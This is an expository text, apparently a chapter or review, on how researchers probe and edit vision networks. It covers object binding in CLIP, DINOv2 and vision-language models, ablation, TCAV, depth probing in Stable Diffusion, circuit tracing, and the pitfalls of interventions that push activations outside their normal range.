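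In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify the surface colour of objects in rendered scenes under many natural lights. The networks stayed largely accurate under lights not used in training, but became less accurate as the researchers removed cues from the scene, as we would expect if the networks used the surroundings to allow for the light. Because the training directly rewarded colour constancy, the result shows that such networks can learn it, but not whether a network trained to name objects would learn it too.

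Rendered scenes usually lack the dirt, scratches and clutter of real ones, so a network trained on photographs may respond oddly to them. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer because they had the same worry about silhouettes and line drawings. If a unit's response changes when the lamp moves in a rendered room, an experimenter should check that the unit responds normally to the room itself.

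### Can a large dataset replace the experiment?

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) makes a general case for experiments of this kind. It disputes the claim that neural networks are the best models of human vision. That claim rests largely on how well the networks classify photographs, predict which photographs people get wrong, and predict brain signals. The paper argues that the datasets behind these results don't test which features are responsible for the good predictions, so a network could predict human vision well while having little in common with it.

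The feature from the first table shows how this can happen. Suppose a brain cell gives 1 for cat shapes and 0 for elephant shapes, whatever the texture. On ordinary photographs of cats and elephants, the feature gives 1.0 and 0.1, so it correlates perfectly with the cell. Across all four pictures in the table, the correlation is only 0.27. More ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the weaker correlation, because the animal's shape and texture match in all of them.

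Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test hypotheses by changing one variable at a time, as psychologists do, instead of competing for the best predictions. They also claim that neural networks account for almost none of the findings in psychology. This claim is much broader than the first, and whether it holds depends on which networks and findings one considers. The argument about datasets doesn't rely on it and applies to the features of any vision network, whether or not anyone proposes that network as a model of the brain.

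Several groups replied in the same journal. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, Golan and colleagues (2023) argued that the failure of particular networks is a normal part of research and leads to better networks. They pointed out that a network, unlike most psychological theories, makes a prediction for any image, including the artificial ones from psychology experiments. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo and colleagues (2023) complained that the critics offered no better model. They also defended shared benchmarks, to which anyone can add new experiments.

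These replies reasonably defend neural networks in vision science, but they leave most of the argument about datasets unanswered. A benchmark that includes the anagrams tests for the arrangement of parts because Doshi and colleagues designed the images to do so, not because the benchmark is large. A better objection is that artificial images are unlike anything a network will process in use. An engineer whose cameras will only ever record cows on grass may not care whether a unit responds to the cow or the grass. Ordinary photographs are the right test for that purpose, but they give the engineer no reason to call the unit a cow detector.

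## Are properties and relations tied to the right objects?

A network's features can all be accurate without indicating which object is red, as in the example of the red cup and the blue plate. Representing which properties belong to the same object is called *binding*.

### Red cubes and blue spheres

Suppose a network has one unit each for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", and represents a photograph by adding up the features of everything in it. In that order, a red cube is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue sphere is (0, 1, 0, 1). A photograph of both gives

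(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

A photograph of a blue cube and a red sphere gives

(0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

If a network represents a scene by adding together the vectors for its features, a red cube and a blue sphere produce the same vector as a blue cube and a red sphere. This is true even if each feature is spread over hundreds of units, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. No probe, however powerful, could tell the two scenes apart from identical vectors.

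The network could have a separate unit for every combination, such as "red cube". With ten colours, ten shapes, ten materials and ten sizes, that would take 10,000 units instead of 40, and the network would have to learn each combination separately. A solution that needs fewer units is to keep one vector per object instead of adding the vectors together. The separate vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) identify which object is red, and the same four units can describe any number of objects.

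A *scene graph* lists the objects with their properties and adds labelled arrows between them to represent relations. If object 1 is a red cube and object 2 is a blue sphere, an arrow labelled "rests on" from 2 to 1 means that the sphere rests on the cube. Reversing the arrow would mean that the cube rests on the sphere. The programs of the 1970s produced this kind of description for toy blocks.

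Most vision networks have no scene graphs or object vectors, but they can link properties by position. If the activation maps for "red" and "cube" are high in the same place, that place links the colour to the shape. The link is lost when a network averages over all positions to produce a single vector. Position is also not enough for objects that spread over many patches, because the grid doesn't show whether a wheel in one patch and a handlebar in another belong to the same bicycle.

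### Things and stuff

Neuroscientists have long asked how the brain combines, or binds, features it processes in separate areas. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, mention Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but can't bind them properly. They also note doubts that vision transformers can group features flexibly, citing a 2020 paper by Greff and colleagues on binding in artificial networks.

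*Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) distinguishes "stuff", such as textures that a few statistics can summarise, from "things", which the brain picks out one by one. When a golden ball rolls behind a blue box, people continue to represent the ball although they can't see it. Cognitive scientists call this lasting record an *object file*. If the ball comes out in a different colour, people may still take it for the same ball. Peters and Kriegeskorte thought that the convolutional networks of the time represented things as stuff, because the networks analysed each video frame separately and had no concept of an object.

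They define an object physically, as whatever comes along when you grab a part of it and pull. Whether two patches show the same object therefore depends on the scene, and similar colours or a shared outline in the picture are only clues.

Binding also matters within an object. *A model for full local image interpretation* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and colleagues, 2021) describes a program meant to find every part that a person can name in a small region, such as a horse's head. These parts include "tip of the ear" but not "curved contour" or "dark region", which describe the image rather than the object. The program tried combinations of points, contours and regions as the eight parts of the head and scored how well the relations between them fitted.

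They compared two versions of the program on ten test images. The version that used mainly the parts' appearance and relative location misplaced 29 of the 80 parts. The other version also used relations such as whether a contour ends inside a region or whether an edge in the image joins two contours, and it misplaced 6. They had found some of these relations by studying pictures that a detector had wrongly classified as horses' heads. The experiment shows that information about roughly where the parts should lie isn't enough for this program. It doesn't show whether a trained network could learn the richer relations by itself.

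### Does CLIP know which thing is red?

CLIP turns a whole photograph into one vector and a caption into another, then scores how closely the two point in the same direction, so it is a natural place to look for the problem with the cube and the sphere. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it with captions that had the same words in a different order, and Lewis and colleagues asked whether CLIP binds concepts. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) repeated this kind of test on three sets of computer-generated scenes. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, for example, the wrong caption would be "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP chose the right caption 50 to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

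CLIP's training may explain this. It rewards the network for matching each photograph with its own caption, and in a varied collection the words in the caption are usually enough to find the match, regardless of their order. When the network has to match a photograph of a red cube and a blue sphere, the other captions rarely include one about a blue cube and a red sphere.

However, the failure could lie in CLIP's image vectors, its text vectors or the comparison between them. Koishigarina and colleagues tested the image vectors with linear probes, one for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for instance, predicted the cube's colour from eight options. Across the three sets, the probes were correct on 95 to 99% of the test images.

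A probe could get the cube's colour right half the time from a vector that listed the two colours in the scene without tying them to objects, so the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a comparison network to report the attributes present without assigning them to objects. Probes on its image vectors scored 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP. In one of the three sets, the attributes depended on whether an object was on the left or the right, so a probe could have used position as a shortcut. The researchers made a version without this link, and the probes still scored 95%.

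In another test, each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time, even with up to 35 objects, while an untrained CLIP stayed at chance. This is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because accurate counts of each color and shape would be enough. A picture of ten green spheres and ten red cubes has ten red things and ten cubes. If a red sphere replaces one of the cubes, there are still ten red things but only nine cubes, and a weighted sum of the counts can detect the difference.

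Since the probes suggested that the image vectors contained the pairings, Koishigarina and colleagues tried to repair the comparison. They left both parts of CLIP frozen and multiplied the text vector by a learned grid of weights *A*:

score = **v**(image) · *A***v**(text)

*A* was trained on pictures with their correct captions and with captions whose attributes had been swapped. It then chose the right caption for 94 to 97% of the test images. A weighted sum can't restore information that is missing from both vectors, so much of CLIP's failure on these scenes must come from how it matches images to text.

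The result is less clear for ordinary photographs. On the benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the repair raised the relation score from 63% to 82%, but the attribute score only from 63% to 69%. Retraining all of CLIP's weights on similar examples gave an attribute score of 71%. Either the vectors contain less information about which object has which attribute in a real photograph, or this training is a poor way to extract it.

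### Where the pairing is stored

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the pairings in the structure of the vectors. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object:

**v**(scene) ≈ **u**(red cube) + **u**(blue sphere)

The researchers estimated **u**(red cube) by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contained a red cube. Sums of these estimates explained 75 to 78% of the variance in three sets of generated images. The researchers could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube. Probes usually decoded the edited vector as the intended new scene.

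They also found that each object vector is roughly the sum of a vector for its colour and one for its shape. If this were exactly true, the problem would return, because both scenes would again give red + cube + blue + sphere. We can write the object vector as

**u**(red cube) = **red** + **cube** + **e**(red cube)

where **e** is whatever is left over for that combination. Only these leftovers can distinguish the two scenes. In CLIP they seem to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues could not predict the object vectors from colours and shapes with a small network, and they concluded that CLIP has in effect memorised the combinations. This would make it hard for the image side and the text side to agree about a combination that neither has met.

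They instead trained small transformers from scratch on generated scenes. With enough variety in the training data, these networks learned to match new combinations, and the leftovers involved products of colour and shape. Products help because their sum can distinguish scenes that contain the same colours and shapes in different pairings. For example, let red and cube be +1, and blue and sphere be −1. A red cube and a blue sphere each have a product of +1, which adds up to +2, while a blue cube and a red sphere add up to −2. The same rule works for any pair of values, so the network doesn't need to memorise combinations.

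One of their comparisons is a reason to be cautious about the probes. On the scenes with animals, probes scored 98% on vectors that the researchers rebuilt from CLIP's object vectors, but they also scored 90% for a comparison labelled "Random", presumably an untrained network. If so, probes can find the pairings in simple scenes largely because the image has passed through a large network, trained or not, and training adds less than CLIP's scores suggest.

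### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Vision transformers keep a vector for every patch, so researchers can test binding before the network reduces the photograph to one vector. Li and colleagues trained a probe to decide from two patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. They used photographs in which people had outlined each object.

A weighted sum of the two vectors can't answer this question well. Suppose one unit is +1 on the left dog and −1 on the right dog. Two patches from the same dog give (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and patches from different dogs give (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the same pattern that made bumps and dents inseparable. The probe therefore multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other:

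score = **x** · *W***y** + *b*

Here *W* is a learned weight matrix. This probe is reasonable because the network's attention step also computes its scores from products of two patch vectors.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a program that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column gives the share of that program's errors that each probe avoided.

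| Network | Best accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large version) | 90.2% | 64% |
| Vision transformer trained to name objects | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

All four are vision transformers, so the large differences suggest that binding depends on what a network has learned to do. DINOv2 learns to match crops that often show the same objects, while MAE may be able to fill in many of its hidden patches from neighbouring colours and textures alone.

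The probe could have succeeded by recognising kinds of object, since two patches of dog usually belong to the same dog. Li and colleagues compared it with a probe that classified each patch and then checked whether the classes matched, and this second probe did worse. They also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the original probe largely separated the cars, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. A researcher who tested only the last layer could therefore have missed the binding.

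Distance is another possible shortcut, because two patches from the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe joined two patches of one object at different distances. For DINOv3 on a large set of everyday photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. The results fitted the curve

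*P*(same) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where *d* is the distance in patches, λ was about 5.5 and *c* about 0.43. The part above 0.43 thus shrinks by 63% with every 5.5 patches.

This is a serious limitation for a scene description. If two dogs stand nose to nose, each dog's nose is closer to the other dog's nose than to its own tail, and a probe that favours nearby patches may group the two noses as one object. Singal also found that the probe had more trouble separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points, about twice what simply comparing the patches' similarity would produce. It remained when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size.

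So the signal seems to combine closeness with similarity of kind, and neither means that two patches belong to the same object. Singal's study is by one independent researcher and tests few layers, and Li and colleagues' results with identical cars suggest that some layers do represent individual objects. But the probe's 90.2% accuracy is an average over near and distant patches, so it overstates how well DINOv2 links distant patches of a large object.

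### Same and different

Some relations, such as whether two shapes are the same, can't be read from either object alone, and no patch of the picture looks like "sameness". Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, gave vision transformers extra training on this relation, using small objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. The easier task was to determine whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. The harder one was to determine whether two pairs showed the same relation. If one pair matches and the other doesn't, the right answer is "different", whatever the objects look like.

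Versions of CLIP and DINOv2 got at least 97% right on new images in both tasks. To find out how, Lepori and colleagues recorded where each patch got its information. In CLIP's first six layers, patches drew mostly on other patches of the same object. Around the sixth layer, they drew more on the other object in the pair, and in the harder task the two pairs then exchanged information. A network with the same design but no earlier training showed no such stages, even on the easier task.

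The order makes sense, because a network has to represent the objects before it can compare them. But the path of the information doesn't show how the network uses it, so the researchers also changed the activations. In the early layers of CLIP, they could replace the part that represented one object's colour without disturbing its shape. If the two objects had differed only in colour, the network now classified them as the same. This is close to one vector per object, with separate entries for its properties.

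In a further test, both objects had the same artificial colour. The network still recognised the match when the colour was a sum of colours it had encountered, and to some extent when it was a blend of them, but not when it was made of random numbers. Its representation of sameness was therefore only partly independent of the things being compared. The images also made binding easier than usual, since each object fitted exactly into one patch or four. The networks had extra training on the relation, so their success shows that they can learn to represent it but doesn't show that they do so for ordinary photographs.

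### How vision-language models look up objects

A *vision-language model* can answer questions about a picture in words. Typically, a vision transformer turns the picture into patch vectors, and a language model processes these together with the question. To say what colour the square is, the model has to find the square and then report the colour there.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, does this. They gave it pictures of coloured shapes in a grid, with captions that described all but one of the shapes, and the model had to describe the missing one. In the middle layers, the activations at the end of the caption showed the missing shape's position. The activations showed its colour and form only in later layers. The model apparently identified the position first and then used it to retrieve the colour and form, much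 as a program might use a row number to look up an entry in a table.

Assouel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of one of two shapes. Without changing the picture, they swapped the shapes' position signals in the model's retrieval layers. The model then reported the other shape's colour in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair. The position signal thus works like a label that connects a shape to its colour, whatever the shape and colour are.

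The position label becomes less reliable when objects share features. The model described the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the 16 objects were distinctive, but 59% when they were every combination of four colours and four shapes. Replacing the position label in these scenes with one taken from the distinctive scenes raised accuracy to 70%, so poor labels cause about half of the difference.

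Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced the labels to their source in five models with 2 to 12 billion weights. They showed a model three coloured squares in a row and asked about the square to the left or right of another. Swapping the vectors of the left and right squares' own patches didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping those of whole vertical strips, including the empty background above and below the squares, did. Information about which square comes first was therefore spread over patches that contain no square, and it came mainly from the vision part of the model. When Cui and colleagues removed this information, the language part rebuilt some of it.

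They then strengthened this signal in photographs of real scenes. For two of the models, this corrected 40% and 54% of the wrong answers about left, right, above and below. Strengthening random directions instead corrected 10% and 13%. In these tests, the researchers chose the strength separately for each question, which makes the result look better, but they report that the gains persisted when they fixed the strength in advance using other examples.

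A scene graph would store the order of the squares in their own entries, but these models store much of it in the patches that show the surrounding wall or sky. Someone who examined only the patches on an object could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had lost the object's position.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found position signals at the words for objects as well. They placed the same object at 16 positions in a grid, recorded the vector at the word for that object, and subtracted the average over all positions. The resulting signals were similar for different objects. Adding the signal for a misleading position to the word's vector switched a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size.

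These labels refer to places in the picture. If the photographer walks to the other side of the table, the cup that was on the left of the plate is now on its right, and its label changes even though nothing on the table has moved. An object file would stay with the cup. Kang and colleagues suspect that this flat grid is also why such models struggle with depth. But Cui and colleagues corrected many mistakes about "in front of" and "behind" by strengthening the same kind of signal, so the signal may also carry some information about depth.

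The labels that tie properties to objects needn't always be positions. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that language models trained only on text mostly found the right item in a list by its position, while models also trained on images shifted to a more symbolic mechanism. Relying on position tends to fail when the list is longer than those seen in training.

### Does a good caption show that the model has a scene description?

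A fluent caption is weak evidence of binding, because a language model can predict the pairings in ordinary scenes. Suppose a vision network's vector lists only "yellow", "red", "banana" and "strawberry". A language model will write "a yellow banana and a red strawberry" from the usual colours of these fruits. Most such captions will be right, even though the vector doesn't record which colour belongs to which fruit.

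Matched pairs of pictures prevent a model from scoring well by guessing each object's usual colour. One picture shows a yellow banana and a red strawberry, the other a red banana and a yellow strawberry, and the model scores only if it describes both correctly. A model that always guesses the usual colours scores zero, and one that guesses at random between the two descriptions for each picture scores 25% on average. A high score would show that the model represents the pairings somewhere.

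The evidence suggests that Qwen2-VL-7B finds an object's position and retrieves its features when the caption gets to it, so the model may not have a complete description of the scene before it starts to write. A scene graph, by contrast, stores a strawberry's colour with the strawberry whether or not the caption mentions it. In Marr's terms, this difference may be small if the model can look up any object quickly, because the colour is then easy to recover. It matters more in a crowded picture, where the lookup can return a neighbouring object's colour without making the caption any less fluent.

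A model that chooses the wrong caption may still encode which properties belong to which objects. CLIP chose between captions at random, although probes could recover these pairings from its image vectors. With the largest commercial models, outside researchers can usually see only the answers. They can test for binding with matched pairs, but they can't check whether the model looks objects up one by one or holds something closer to a scene graph.

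## Does the network use the scene information it carries?

Swapping position signals inside Qwen2-VL-7B changed which colour the model reported, so the model must have been using those signals. A probe can't establish this, because the rest of the network may not use information that the probe can read from the activations.

To test use, researchers change the activations while the image stays the same, and see what happens to the output. The simplest of these interventions removes a unit by setting it to zero. Another adds a multiple of a direction **v** to the activations **h**, which turns the corresponding feature up or down. A swap, often called *activation patching*, gives a feature the value it has on a different image:

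**h**′ = **h** + (*p*′ − *p*)**v**

Here *p* is the feature's value on the present image and *p*′ is its value on the other one. If the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), activations of (3, 4) have a feature value of 5. If the value on the other image is 10, the swap gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), whose feature value is 10.

### Removing units from a classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units from a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time, and ranked the units by how much each removal worsened recognition of one type of place. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs, without retraining it.

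The four most important units for ski resorts were the ones for snow, mountains, trees and houses mentioned earlier. The middle column of the table shows how accurately the network tells ski resorts from all other places. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
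| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other types of place. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a type reduced accuracy on that type to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

These figures bear on an older dispute. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) re-examined a finding that removing units selective for one class harms a classifier's overall accuracy no more than removing other units does. In a classifier of 365 types of place, each type contributes at most 0.27 percentage points to overall accuracy, so a unit could be essential for recognizing ski resorts and still hardly affect the total.

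The names of the four units fit their effect, since one would expect a network to use snow and mountains to recognize a ski resort. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had started from the names and predicted which places the network would recognize less accurately without those units. Even then, as with the grass under the cows, the drop in accuracy wouldn't show whether a unit responds to snow or to any white, grainy texture.

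Another result from the same study gives a reason to doubt the units' names. Bau and colleagues altered the pixels of a ski resort photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, but the network then classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, tree and house units fell, and those of the units for beds, sofas and people's heads rose. The network evidently uses these units, but their values can change a lot when the scene hasn't changed.

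### Switching objects on and off in a generator

Bau and colleagues also studied an image generator trained on photographs of churches, where the effect of an edit is visible in the picture. They set the 20 units that best matched trees to zero and generated 10,000 pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed much the same. The pictures showed walls and windows where the trees had been.

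The researchers considered this a strong sign that the generator had modelled parts of the building that the trees hid. But the later layers might have filled the gap after the removal with whatever usually continues a wall. A probe that found the hidden windows in the activations before the removal would support the first explanation.

They also forced 20 door units to high values at chosen places. This usually produced a door of a suitable size and style on a building, most easily where there had been a window. It almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units therefore depends on what the other units represent nearby, so they don't simply paint a door-shaped pattern. The generator could have learned this from training photographs in which doors appear on buildings, without representing why they appear there.

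### How a class responds to a concept

*TCAV* (testing with concept activation vectors), introduced by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures whether a concept chosen by the user affects a class. Suppose the user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer. The direction in which it separates them, **v**, represents "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV then calculates

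*S* = ∇*h* · **v**

where *h* is the network's score for "zebra" and ∇*h* lists how much the score would rise per unit of increase in each activation. If ∇*h* is (2, −1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.04. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

Even a random set of pictures yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This ruled out an apparent link between zebras and dots.

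They also built a test with a roughly known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture rather than the caption. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, they relied on it more when the captions had been less reliable. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. But people who saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

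A high TCAV score can still come from a tiny effect, because the score counts only whether *S* is positive. The score also depends on the user's examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. A direction for "striped" could similarly represent a pattern in the picture, stripes on an animal's coat, or both.

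### Editing depth in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from random noise by removing some of the noise at each step, guided by a text prompt. Its "scene" is whatever the finished picture depicts, since no camera recorded a real one. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested a version trained without explicit depth information.

They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 with usable labels. MiDaS estimated the relative distance of every region, and another network marked the main object in the foreground. Linear probes then learned to predict both from the generator's activations. To score the foreground probe, they used the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap of two regions *A* and *B*:

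Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

At the last step, the probe's average Dice coefficient was 0.85, the score for two 1,000-pixel regions that share 850 pixels. The best result with an untrained network was 0.30. For distance, the probe's average error was 0.47, while the lowest with an untrained network was 0.95. Most of this information was already there at the fifth step, when the picture still looked like noise. MiDaS couldn't recover the layout of one hotel room from the unfinished picture until step 11.

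To test whether the generator used the information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. The generator then finished the picture from the same prompt and initial noise. They made five edits for each of 371 test pictures. The median overlap between the intended outline and the object was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with 0.46 in the originals.

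In a similar experiment, they shifted the whole depth map and edited the first three steps. The median error between the intended map and the new picture's map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture, a 38% reduction.

An edit of this kind can have three outcomes, and each has more than one explanation.

| Outcome | Most direct explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The layout changes as the edited map predicts | The generator uses these activations to set the depth of the scene | The activations represent something that accompanies depth, or the edit worked by a route the generator doesn't normally use |
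| The picture changes in some other way, for example in style | The activations matter, but don't stand for depth | The edit pushed the activations so far that the generator no longer worked normally |
| The picture doesn't change | The generator doesn't use this information at this layer and step | Other activations still hold the original layout, or the edit was too small |

The main results only partly fit the first row, since the new depth maps were still well short of the intended ones. But they are good evidence that the network uses the scene information. The researchers chose each shift at random before the edit, and damage to the activations alone would be unlikely to move an object to the chosen place.

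The third outcome also occurred. Late in the process, edits could no longer effectively move the object, presumably because the partly finished picture had already fixed the layout. The probes were still at least as accurate as at the start. The object's position could therefore be read from the activations during most of the process, but the generator used these activations to place the object only in the early steps.

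### Tracing a decision through a vision transformer

These experiments concern one feature or group of units at a time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, tried to trace the whole path from early features to the network's answer. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total for each image patch, called the *residual stream*. They trained sparse autoencoders on this total at each layer of three networks, and used the resulting features as a simplified substitute for the original computation.

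They then estimated how much each feature *u* affects the answer through a feature *d* in the next layer:

importance = (effect of *d* on the answer) × (effect of *u* on *d*) × (*u* − *u*₀)

where *u*₀ is the median value of *u* over many images. Say that *u* is 6 and its median is 1. If raising *u* by 1 raises *d* by 0.4, and raising *d* by 1 raises the class score by 0.5, the importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that matter most to those, and so on back to the start. The selected features and their connections form a *circuit*.

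In the early layers, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple consisted mainly of features for green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. In another circuit, features for colour contrast fed line features, which fed curve features, much as Olah and his colleagues had found in InceptionV1.

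Because the importance values are only estimates, the researchers also ran the network with everything outside the circuit held at its median value. They measured the share of the class score that the circuit preserved:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

If the full network gives 10, the circuit gives 8 and using median values everywhere gives 2, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points between the median baseline and the full network, so its faithfulness is 75%. Over 1,500 images and a range of circuit sizes, faithfulness averaged 94.1% for a transformer trained to name objects, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Random circuits scored 27 to 30%.

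The evidence for the connections within a circuit is weaker than the evidence that the circuit as a whole accounts for the network's answer. When the researchers switched off the selected features in one layer, the selected features in later layers lost about 54% of their activation on average, but even in random circuits the loss was 31 to 36%.

One application deals with a problem similar to that of the cow and the grass. In the circuit for "freight car", one feature stood for graffiti, which often covers freight cars in the training photographs. For seven classes with a known false cue of this kind, the researchers found the feature for the cue from a single image and switched it off. The probability that the network ranks a photograph of the real object above one that contains only the false cue rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that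 requires analysing all the training images of each class raised the same probability to 91.7%. The edit changed the output as one would expect if the feature stood for graffiti, so the feature meets the condition of use.

The circuits can't show whether properties belong to the same object, because the method averages each feature over all patches. The method also doesn't explain how attention moves information between patches.

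### Steering features in CLIP

CLIP produces a vector instead of a picture, so editing one of its features has no visible effect by itself. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) passed the edited vectors to Kandinsky 2.2, a separate generator that draws pictures from CLIP vectors. The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the vectors of 1.4 million images, which yielded about 58,000 usable features. They included dog breeds, times of day and the presence of three of something, but also image borders and compression artefacts, which are properties of the picture rather than the scene.

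Daujotas previewed a feature's effect by increasing it in the vector of a standard picture and generating a new picture from the result with the image generator Kandinsky. In a random sample of 200 features, a human rater judged that 88% of the new pictures clearly showed the intended change. This is better evidence for a feature's name than its top images alone, because it also tests whether the name suggested by those images matches the effect of the edit.

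However, the experiment shows how Kandinsky uses CLIP's vectors, not how CLIP uses them to match images with captions. CLIP might not use a direction for matching even if Kandinsky uses it to generate images. Daujotas also turned features up to 7.5 times the highest value found in the image collection. A reader who tried the public demonstration commented that steering tends to push the model well outside its normal range and spoil its output.

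### Edits outside the normal range

Even a swap between two real images can produce activations that no image would. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a distance of 1 of (0, 0). One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If a researcher copies the first unit's value from the first image into the second image's activations, the result is (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1.41.

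*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such shifts with three common types of intervention on language models. A shift can be harmless if it affects only what later layers ignore. But the researchers also built a small network in which a shift makes the result misleading. They edited an input of class B to make the network classify it as A, and it did. For one kind of B input, though, this answer came entirely from a unit that is zero for every normal input of either class, so the edit did not show how the network normally recognises A.

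When the researchers moved the edited activations back among those of real A inputs, the effect disappeared, so this is one way to check a result. Another is to measure how unusual the edited activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, uses the distance

*D* = √((**a** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**))

where **a** is the edited vector, **μ** is the normal average, and Σ records how much the activations vary and vary together. For a single unit, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a unit averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 and an edit sets it to 30, *D* is 12.5. By default, the library flags anything above 2. The limit can't be the same for long vectors, since normal activations with 768 entries would typically have a *D* of about √768, or 28. Researchers who apply the check to a vision transformer should therefore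 set the limit from real images.

Grant and colleagues also trained edits to stay close to normal activations, and this didn't make the edits less effective. They caution that this lowers the risk of misleading results but doesn't eliminate it. A simpler precaution is to replace a removed unit's value with its average or median instead of zero, because zero may be unusual for that unit.

### Idle paths

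An edit can also work through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input *x*. Its three units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Without any edits, only the third unit affects the output. The first contains *x*, but the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is zero for every input. Now suppose the input is 3 and a researcher swaps in the value for an input of 7 along the direction halfway between the first two units. By the formula for a swap, the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the second, normally zero, passed it to the output. Although the edit never changed the third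 unit, the result makes it look as if the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

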